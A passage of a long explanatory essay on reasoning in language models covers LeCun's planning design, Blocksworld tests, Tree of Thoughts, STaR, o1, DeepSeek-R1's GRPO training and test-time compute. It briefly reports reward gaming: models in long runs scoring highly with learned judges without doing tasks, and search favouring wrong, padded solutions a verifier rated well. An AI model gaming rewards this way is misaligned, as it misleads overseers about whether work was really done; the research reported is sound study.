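By 2023, chat models often wrote out their reasoning unprompted, yet several well-known researchers still described them as System 1 only. They mainly objected that a chain of thought follows a single line of reasoning. Each step builds on the ones before it, and the models of those years seldom went back to change earlier steps. The critics wanted systems that could compare several lines of reasoning before choosing one, as a chess program compares moves, and that could use extra time to find their own mistakes.

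### LeCun's two modes

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design for such a system in a position paper of June 2022, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The design gives a machine two ways of choosing an action, which LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, had presented in a talk that April. In Mode-1, a perception module summarises the current situation and a policy immediately outputs an action. Mode-2 takes longer:

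1. The "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions.
2. A world model, a network that predicts how situations change, works out where the sequence would lead.
3. A cost module scores the predicted situations, with lower scores for better ones.
4. The actor changes the sequence to reduce the total cost, and repeats this until it finds a good plan.
5. The machine carries out the first action or first few actions.

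The machine can then train its Mode-1 policy on the actions that Mode-2 chose, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. Engineers use a version of Mode-2, called model-predictive control, to run machinery. According to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), which summarises LeCun's proposal, the main difference is that his world model is learned. Learning is needed for tasks such as clearing a dinner table, because nobody can write down the rules for them.

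Chain-of-thought prompting isn't Mode-2, because the model writes one sequence and no other part of the system predicts where it leads or compares it with alternatives. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) still listed the ability to "reason like 'System 2' in humans" among the things AI lacked. One of his reasons was that a language model performs a constant number of computational steps between input and output. That number is constant only for each token, and a longer chain of thought uses more steps, so this is a weak argument against models that reason in writing.

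He also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

This probability falls towards zero as answers get longer, for the same reason that small errors could make AutoGPT fail on long tasks. LeCun thought only a major redesign could fix this. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one wrong 5% of the time. It will reach the right answer 36% of the time if every error is fatal, but 82% of the time if it corrects four errors out of five. So the argument depends on how well a model can correct itself, and in 2024 the evidence on that was not encouraging.

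### Where a single line of steps failed

In March 2023, Microsoft researchers who had early access to GPT-4 published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper is mostly enthusiastic, but one part describes failures of planning. The researchers asked for a short poem whose last line repeated the words of the first in reverse order, with both lines making sense. GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", which is nonsense in reverse. To do better, it would have had to work out the last line before writing the first.

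The researchers also asked GPT-4 to change one number on the left of 9 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 72 to make the total 99. Replacing the 4 with a 7 works, but GPT-4 failed even though the prompt told it to start with a plan. The researchers compared its output to Kahneman's fast thinking and suggested that the model lacked a slow component to oversee the process. They chose these examples to illustrate a weakness, so the examples don't show how common that weakness was.

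Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested language models on problems made up of many smaller ones, including long multiplication and logic puzzles. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. After training on a very large number of examples, GPT-3 was almost perfect at problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, even when it wrote out the steps. The researchers concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations from their training data, and that small errors then spread through the rest of the work.

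LeCun cites this study to support his formula. It is reasonable evidence that errors accumulated, but not that the models needed search. Long multiplication doesn't require choosing between approaches, so a model that fails at it needs to execute the steps more reliably or check them.

### Stacking blocks under other names

Researchers at Arizona State University, led by Subbarao Kambhampati, built a planning test that a program could mark. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) point out that everyday planning questions can't show whether a model is planning or recalling. A model that produces a good wedding plan may have read hundreds of them.

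Their main test is Blocksworld, a standard exercise in automated planning. Several coloured blocks stand on a table or on each other, and the model must list the moves that produce a given arrangement. It can hold only one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top. The prompt states all the rules, and a program checks whether the plan works.

In one example, a yellow block sits on an orange one, a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan has four moves: lift yellow off orange, put it down, pick up orange, and place it on red. GPT-4 also took red off blue and put it on the table, which was unnecessary, but its plan still counted as correct because it reached the goal.

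"Mystery" Blocksworld is the same problem with different words. For instance, picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting it down becomes "succumb". Another version uses random strings of characters. The prompt still defines what every action requires and what it changes, so each plan for the original has an exact counterpart. A conventional planning program uses only these definitions, so it does equally well with any wording, but a model that relies on what it has read about stacking blocks loses that help.

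Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 600 problems in each version:

| Version | One solved example | No example | One example with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 206 (34.3%) | 210 (35.0%) | 214 (35.7%) |
| Mystery, misleading words | 26 (4.3%) | 1 (0.2%) | 54 (9.0%) |
| Mystery, random strings | 12 (2.0%) | 0 (0%) | Not reported |

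For the written steps in the last column, the model had to describe the position of the blocks before each move, explain why the move was legal, and then describe the new position. On ordinary Blocksworld, this solved only eight more problems out of 600, which could easily be chance. Keeping track of the blocks evidently wasn't the main difficulty, or the written record would have helped more. Even with such a record, the model still has to choose the right move and go back when a move turns out badly.

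The fall from 34% to 4% is strong evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar words, but weaker evidence that it could not plan at all, because unfamiliar or misleading words make a problem harder to follow as well as harder to recall. People would probably also make more mistakes if "attack" meant picking something up, but they would be unlikely to fail almost every time, especially with three to five blocks and as much paper as they wanted. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that ordinary language models were still doing badly on the Mystery version in September 2024, and that OpenAI's new reasoning models scored much higher.

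Kambhampati's 2024 essay *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* describes language models as "an external System 1 for us all". He thinks they do "approximate retrieval", rebuilding plausible text word by word from their training text without storing it exactly. He therefore thought they could be useful for generating ideas that other software could check. His group had tested this by giving GPT-4's faulty plans to a conventional planner called LPG, which repaired them in fewer search steps than it needed when starting from an empty or random plan. The division of labour was much like AlphaGo's, with the language model supplying a rough guess and the planner doing the search.

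### Tree of Thoughts

Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, used GPT-4 for both jobs. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, their method works like this:

1. Propose. The model lists possible first operations. It might suggest 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, or 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
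2. Evaluate. A separate prompt asks the model whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, and it answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Nothing works for 10, 13 and 13, so a good evaluation rules that option out.
3. Select. An ordinary program keeps the five most promising options and asks the model to continue from each. From 4, 4 and 10, it can take 10 − 4 = 6 and then 4 × 6 = 24.

This version permanently drops weak options. For small crosswords, the researchers used a search that follows one sequence of guesses until the model judges that some remaining clue has become impossible to solve, then backtracks and tries another word. The method got 60% of the words right, but only 20% without backtracking.

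On 100 hard games of 24, GPT-4 solved 4% with chain-of-thought prompting and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. Both methods used the same network, so the improvement came entirely from how the program used it. The comparison somewhat favors Tree of Thoughts, because its search generated almost as many tokens per game as 100 chains of thought. When chain-of-thought prompting got 100 attempts at each game and needed only one to be right, it solved 49%. Independent attempts with a 4% chance each would have solved 98%, so GPT-4 must have been repeating the same mistakes. Search helped partly by making it consider other openings.

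This kind of search never became a general product, probably because someone has to design it anew for each kind of task. In the Game of 24, a step is one operation, and it is fairly easy to judge whether the three numbers left after the first step can still make 24. In drafting a contract, it is much less clear what counts as a step or how a model should score half a draft. When people can specify these things exactly, they often don't need a language model. There are only 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 ways to choose the three operations in a game of 24, and a simple program can try them all in a fraction of a second. Kambhampati's combination of GPT-4 and LPG has the same limitation, because LPG needs a correct formal description of the problem.

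Hand-built control programs did better in software engineering, where a system can run its code and see what fails. In his June 2024 essay *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Leopold Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, while the coding product Devin solved 14% to 23%. He admits that he does not know how well Devin works in practice.

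### Whether "System 2" meant anything definite

Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a more practical definition in his talk *Intro to Large Language Models* (November 2023). He described current models as having only System 1. He wanted their accuracy to keep rising with thinking time, so that a user could tell a model to take half an hour over a question and get a better answer. Voting among many chains of thought already improved accuracy in this way, but it helped only when the right answer was also the most common one.

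Karpathy also pointed out that language in general has no quick, automatic signal of success like the result of a Go game, which is an obstacle to self-improvement. He thought models might still improve themselves in narrow fields where a program can check the answer.

Definitions varied so much that some people complained "System 2" had come to mean whatever AI could not yet do. This is partly fair as a description of the field. Bengio's 2019 version included causal understanding and generalisation to new situations, while Karpathy's required only that more time give better answers. Michal Kosinski had tested language models with trick questions, which the older GPT-3 failed. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that he saw "System 2-like processing" as soon as a prompt got the model to reason in steps. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) likewise counts both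 tree search and chain of thought as System 2, a definition that language models already met by 2022.

The complaint is much less fair to the individual critics. LeCun (2023) described System 2 in the same words as in April 2022, as reasoning "beyond feed-forward" computation, and LeCun (2026) still proposes a search over a world model and cites the 2022 paper. His target has stayed the same, though he can be accused of defining it by his own design, so that a language model might reason well and still not qualify. The complaint doesn't fit Kambhampati's test, because older AI could already pass it. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solves all 600 Mystery problems in about a quarter of a second each. Anyone can also measure what Karpathy's graph plots.

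### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, was much more optimistic than LeCun or Kambhampati. He thought models already had most of the ability they needed but were "hobbled" in obvious ways, and he called removing these obstacles "unhobbling". One example was chain-of-thought prompting. He estimated that, for mathematics and reasoning problems, it was worth more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

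He expected a larger gain from letting models think for longer. GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently before it went wrong or got stuck, which he likened to a person thinking for a few minutes. To go further, it had to learn to notice errors, plan and search over possible solutions. He suggested that "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) might be enough to teach it these skills, which he called a "System II outer loop".

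| | GPT-4 in mid-2024, by his account | With long deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used coherently on one problem | Hundreds | Millions |
| Equivalent time for a person | A few minutes | Several months |
| Equivalent increase in training compute | — | About 1,000-fold, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
| Form of use | Short answers in a chat | Whole projects, carried out independently over weeks |

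The times are based on the assumption that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, so a working week is 240,000 tokens. In Jones's experiments with Hex, about 15 times more search could replace ten times more training. Aschenbrenner got the 1,000-fold figure by applying that rate to a 10,000-fold increase in thinking. This is a long extrapolation, since Jones had increased the search only 512-fold, and in a board game with exact rules. Aschenbrenner wrote only that the gain might be this large if a similar relationship held for language models.

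He expected models to become more useful fairly abruptly. Firms would need a lot of time to rebuild their work around partly capable systems, but they could give tasks to a "drop-in remote worker" much as they would to a new employee. He thought such a worker could exist by 2027, but allowed that unhobbling might stall and leave only expert chatbots.

Besides deliberation, he thought this worker needed to learn about its employer, as new staff do in their first month, and to be able to use a computer like anyone else. If models learned to think for much longer but firms hardly benefited, he could therefore say that the worker still lacked one or both of these other abilities. The forecast about deliberation alone is easier to check, because it specifies how long models would think, how they would be trained to do it and how large the gain would be.

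## 2024–2025: training models to reason at length

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach language models to plan and to notice their own errors. That September, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers now call such systems reasoning models. In the basic method, which dates from 2022, a model attempts problems with known answers, and training makes it more likely to write the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers.

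### Training on the solutions that worked

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with a large set of questions and answers but only about ten worked solutions. Their method, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats four steps:

1. The model sees the worked solutions and writes a chain of thought and an answer for each question.
2. A program keeps the chains that end in the right answer.
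3. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt now includes the right answer as a hint, and the model writes a chain that leads to it. The program keeps these chains too, but removes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything the program kept, and the new model starts the next round.

Without the third step, the loop eventually stops improving, because the model learns nothing from problems it can't solve.

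With this method, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, about 12 points higher than when it was trained to answer directly. A model 30 times larger, trained to answer directly, scored 73.0%. GPT-J also learned to add numbers of up to five digits with 89.5% accuracy, although at first it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right even with written steps. Training failed from the start with the older, smaller GPT-2, so the method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

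Zelikman and colleagues modelled their loop on expert iteration, in which a game-playing network learns from its own search. In their loop, a check of the final answer replaces the search. This check can pass bad reasoning. For example, a solution to 3 × 4 + 5 with the steps 3 × 4 = 11 and 11 + 5 = 17 would pass, because the two errors cancel out.

One remedy is a verifier that rates every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a process reward model and contrasts it with an outcome reward model, which rates the result. Another remedy is to learn from wrong solutions as well. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes a successor called V-STaR that used them to help train a verifier, and reports accuracy gains of 4% to 17% on mathematics and programming tests.

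### o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and compared it with GPT-4o, the company's existing chat model. The main test was the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for top high-school mathematics students in the United States.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
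| Graduate-level physics questions | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Graduate-level biology questions | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |

The text of the announcement gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% instead of 9.3%, which hardly affects the comparison. OpenAI also reported that o1 scored 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. Voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by only four points, so repeated sampling from the older model did not match the gains from the new training.

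The table somewhat overstates what customers gained that day, because they could not yet use the full o1, which OpenAI generally tested at its maximum thinking time. OpenAI also didn't say whether o1 and GPT-4o started from the same underlying model, so some of the gap between them may have come from other changes.

The gains varied by subject, with more than 30 points in physics but fewer than 8 in biology. OpenAI also had people compare anonymous answers that o1-preview and GPT-4o gave to difficult open-ended prompts. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks. OpenAI concluded that the model did not suit every use. Sprague and colleagues had found much the same division in the benefits of chain-of-thought prompting.

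OpenAI showed users a summary of each chain of thought and hid the original, partly for competitive reasons. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" but didn't describe it. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model.

### R1-Zero's training loop

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models, R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero has the simpler training. DeepSeek took a base model, meaning one that had learned only to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning without first showing it any worked solutions. Each training step has four parts:

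1. Sample. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The prompt asks it to put its reasoning first and its answer afterwards, each between its own markers.
2. Score. A program awards points for a correct answer, or for code that passes its tests, and for using the markers properly. These are verifiable rewards, and neither depends on what the reasoning contains.
3. Compare. The program works out how much better or worse each answer did than the others to the same question.
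4. Update. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison gives each answer an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where rᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, *G* is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers to 17 × 24 and only one is right. Leaving out the points for format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

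| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 368 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The advantage applies to the whole text of an answer, so every step that led to 408 becomes more likely, including steps that did not help. If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so a correct answer has a larger effect when correct answers are rare. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

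The update then changes the network's parameters to increase

mean over the group of [min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β × KL].

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer *i* under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a good answer by more than 20% brings no further benefit, which keeps a single lucky answer from changing the model too much. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, several teams left this penalty out and still got strong results.

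DeepSeek had introduced this algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual alternative trains a second network, often about as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of computation. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for this kind of training.

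The loop is simpler than AlphaGo Zero's because it has no value network or search tree. It also doesn't use step-by-step verifiers. Guo and colleagues used no learned judge for reasoning problems because they had seen that, in long training runs, models learn to get high scores from such judges without doing the task properly.

### What the training changed

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million sampled answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. Its answers also grew steadily longer on average, and came to include hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning.

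Accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Letting the model deliberate longer produced the sharpest jump in the run, and the rest of the improvement was more gradual.

The model also began to correct itself. In one example, an intermediate version is partway through solving an equation when it writes "Wait, wait" and goes back to the first line. At one point in training, the use of "wait" rose suddenly. LeCun's argument that long answers must fail assumed that a model never recovers from an error, but this model at least sometimes did, with no change to its architecture. Booch and colleagues' separate controller also turned out to be unnecessary, since the finished R1 model writes more for harder problems.

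But *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding a model for right answers does not ensure that its written reasoning affects the answer, or that a second model can work out the answer from that reasoning alone.

R1-Zero's chains of thought were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of readable examples. It followed this with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then fine-tuning on a mixture that included writing and other general tasks, and then a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

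| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Estimated user preference (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 87.6% |
| Editing code (Aider-Polyglot) | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 43.2% | 49.2% |

R1-Zero and R1 are almost equally good at competition mathematics, but R1 is much better at following instructions and at giving answers people are likely to prefer. Guo and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning on reasoning had little effect on the results of the preference tests. The six-skill model would lead us to expect this. R1-Zero could reason but lacked other things a user needs, which DeepSeek had to supply separately.

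### Whether the training creates the ability

Guo and colleagues write that base models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning. DeepSeek's base model was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. It is therefore unclear whether reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to reason or made it do reliably what the base model could already do occasionally.

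Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Consider a test with only two problems:

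| Model | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is 15 times better with one attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that training made models find good solutions more often but did not add new ones.

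With enough attempts, a model can get right answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even random guessing would hit a given answer about 23% of the time in 256 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 primary-school problems and for five of six AIME problems, leaving out one they could not judge. The AIME sample is tiny, but the programming results are also evidence against luck, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

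### Longer training and new combinations

Yue and colleagues tested the training methods of early 2025 and suggested that longer training might give a different result. *ProRL*, another 2025 paper, argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve. But *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that when a run was simply continued, performance sometimes levelled off, and programming scores once fell sharply. Replacing the reference copy of the model and restarting the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) allowed further gains. A short run that has stopped improving is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit.

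*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies a more specific obstacle. The problems that most need new reasoning are the ones the model always fails, and these give no training signal, as when all four answers in a group are wrong. The paper argues that a curriculum, which orders problems so that the model can build up to the hard ones, can extend its reasoning beyond the base model's limit.

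*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities by improving simple skills until the model can combine them. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and has a 22% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the whole problem 60% of the time. This is a new ability if "ability" means solving the whole problem, which the base model could rarely do, but not if it means doing the individual steps, which it could already do.

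### Knowing when to use a skill

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce trained models' reasoning with their base models. They sorted the sentences in each trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or returning to an earlier step. For each type, they found a change to the base model's activations that made it write that kind of sentence. The base model then wrote the text, while signals from the trained model determined when to apply each change.

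For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the combined system recovered an average of about 76% of the improvement in mathematics while changing only 5% to 12% of the tokens. The largest base model scored 61% on a set of competition problems, compared with 82% for the combined system and 96% for the trained model. Randomly chosen types of change recovered much less, so the choice of skill at each point mattered.

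But the method recovered only 11% on average for distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues infer that imitation teaches new skills while reinforcement learning mostly teaches when to use existing ones, though they acknowledge that their method may work less well on distilled models. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, let models solve problems that their base models could not.

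Zhang, Lu and colleagues published a more direct test in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). They trained a base model with 4 billion parameters and ran the original and trained versions on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote each token as usual unless the two models' first choices differed, in which case the system used the trained model's choice.

| System | One attempt | At least one success in 256 |
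|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 61.6% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | Not reported |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at fixed points | 4.5% | Not reported |
| Base model with the trained model's choices | 18.4% | 67.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 61.4% |

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but these recovered 90.5% of the gain. That is still around 250 tokens in an average answer, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards. Most were ordinary changes of wording. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" by rule made its results worse, so imitating the look of self-correction is not enough.

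In the last column, the base model catches up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues also found. The column also shows that the trained model's choices can be useful without the usual loss of variety. The combined system solved more problems in 256 attempts than the trained model did, although its lead over the base model could be chance. Zhang and colleagues note that results from a mixture of two models can't prove that training created new lines of reasoning.

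These experiments favour the view that reinforcement learning mostly draws out skills a model already has, at least in short runs on small models. Zhang and colleagues' training raised AIME accuracy from 10% to 19%, while DeepSeek's raised it from 16% to 78% with a model more than 100 times larger. None of the experiments tested where a gain that large comes from, so larger runs may add something that smaller ones don't.

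### What this means for the missing ingredient

Language models could deliberate to some extent before 2024. They had been writing out steps since 2022, and base models occasionally checked their work or backtracked. Reinforcement learning made this much more reliable, and the missing-ingredient argument depends on that reliability. In the six-skill model, raising reasoning from 0.16 to 0.78 multiplies task success by almost five, whether training created the skill or brought out one the model already had.

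A high pass@256 is also of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right, such as a client seeking advice on a contract, who needs the first answer to be good. Where a program can check answers, many attempts by a base model can partly replace the training, but this costs much more per question.

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do, it could not have worked well until base models were good enough. That would help explain why reasoning training succeeded when it did, and it fits GPT-2's failure in the STaR experiments. Years of larger training runs on text had prepared for the jump that appeared when OpenAI and DeepSeek added reinforcement learning, so reasoning training may get credit for some of what those earlier runs contributed.

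Guo and colleagues think the training needs hard questions, plenty of computation and a reliable way to check answers, which suggests it will work less well where any of these is missing. They had no reliable check for tasks such as writing, so they relied on examples made by people and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. Software engineering has tests, but they took so long to run that DeepSeek did little of this training there, and R1 was not much better at it than the company's ordinary chat model.

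## 2024–2026: deliberation as an adjustable amount of computation

Reasoning training produced models that tend to do better when they write more, so someone has to decide how much they should write. On this view, deliberation is an amount of inference compute that people can buy more or less of, and whether a model "has System 2" matters less than how much accuracy the extra compute adds and what it costs.

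### Longer chains and repeated attempts

A model can spend more inference compute on a question by writing a longer chain of thought or by writing several separate chains, from which another procedure picks an answer. A longer chain allows more steps that build on earlier ones and gives the model a chance to correct itself. Separate chains can start from different ideas and run in parallel, which shortens the wait for users.

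Repeated attempts are easier to analyse. If each of *k* independent attempts has probability *p* of being right, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the formula behind pass@k. When *p* is 5% and *k* is 50, this is 92%. A 50% chance of at least one right answer requires roughly 0.7/*p* attempts, which is 14 when *p* is 5%, 69 when it is 1% and 693 when it is 0.1%.

Researchers don't know *p* in practice, so they collect *N* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how often *k* attempts picked at random from the *N* would include a correct one. If 5 of 100 attempts are correct, ten picked at random will include at least one correct attempt 42% of the time.

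Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tried this with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. (This is Bradley Brown, not the Noam Brown who built poker programs.) They measured the share of problems that at least one attempt solved:

| Model | Test | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Real software problems (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |
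| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |
| All Pythia models | Programming contests | 0% | 0% with 10,000 |

On SWE-bench Lite, the best system with one attempt had solved 43%. The share solved rose smoothly, by an average of five points each time the number of attempts doubled. Some of Pythia-160M's 57% is probably luck, because the model is tiny and the mathematics test checks only final answers. The last row shows the limit of the method. If *p* is zero or very close to it, no practical number of attempts will help.

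### Recognising the right answer

The formula counts a success whenever one of the attempts is right, even if nobody can tell which. Voting, the self-consistency method of 2022, selects the most common answer, so when the model gives some wrong answer more often than the right one, more attempts only make the wrong result more certain.

A checker that makes mistakes is also less useful when right answers are rare. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 50 attempts with *p* = 0.05, it accepts on average 2.5 right answers and 4.75 wrong ones, so about a third of what it accepts is right. Out of 500 attempts with *p* = 0.005, it still accepts 2.5 right answers on average, but also about 50 wrong ones, so only about 5% of what it accepts is right.

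This is roughly what happened when Brown and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. Raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then tried to pick the final answer by voting, with a learned scoring model, and with a combination of the two. Over the same increase in attempts, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems correct.

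The researchers judged over 90% of 105 chains of reasoning that led to right answers on easier word problems to be sound, so a better checker would have had sound reasoning to recognize. Software tests are better than voting but still imperfect. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. Of the 122 contest problems that the researchers could check, 35 had tests that rejected some known correct solutions.

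Where good tests exist, several attempts by a cheap model can solve more problems than one attempt by an expensive model. Using the same tools, DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite in five attempts per problem, for about $11 in total. In one attempt per problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51 and GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. But a programmer with a new bug may not yet have a test to check whether a fix works.

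### Thinking longer or using a larger model

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared ways of using a fixed amount of computation on 500 competition mathematics problems. They fine-tuned one version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its earlier answers, and trained a verifier to score individual steps. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

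On easy problems, repeatedly revising one answer worked best, probably because the first try was already nearly right. Harder problems needed a mix of revisions and fresh starts. Choosing the method to suit the difficulty could match the usual approach, picking the best of many independent attempts, with about a quarter of the compute. That figure does not include the compute used to measure the difficulty.

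More computation sometimes made results worse. On easy problems, search guided by the verifier became less accurate as its budget grew, apparently because it found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly, including some padded with repetitive steps. The revising model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so the system needed voting or the verifier to choose among the model's answers. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the problems.

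Snell and colleagues also compared extra thinking by this model with a model about 14 times larger, at equal total compute. By standard approximations, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and use takes two per parameter for each token written. Let *R* be the number of tokens that the model will write over its lifetime divided by the number in its training text. Instead of making the model *M* times larger, a developer could let the small one use

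M + 3(M − 1)/R

times as much inference compute. With *M* = 14, this gives:

| Use of the model | R | Inference compute for the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.16 | 258 times |
| Medium | 0.79 | 63 times |
| Heavy | 22 | 16 times |

The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems or under light use, and the larger one did better on hard problems or under heavy use. As in Jones's experiments with Hex, the right balance depends on how much people will use the system.

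*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme example, in which a model with 1 billion parameters and a well-chosen method for using extra computation beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. But the best method depended heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty tested eight open models and also found that no method was always best. For a given type of model, though, the best method's performance rose steadily with the amount of computation, which supports the idea of deliberation as a quantity.

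### Two settings of o3

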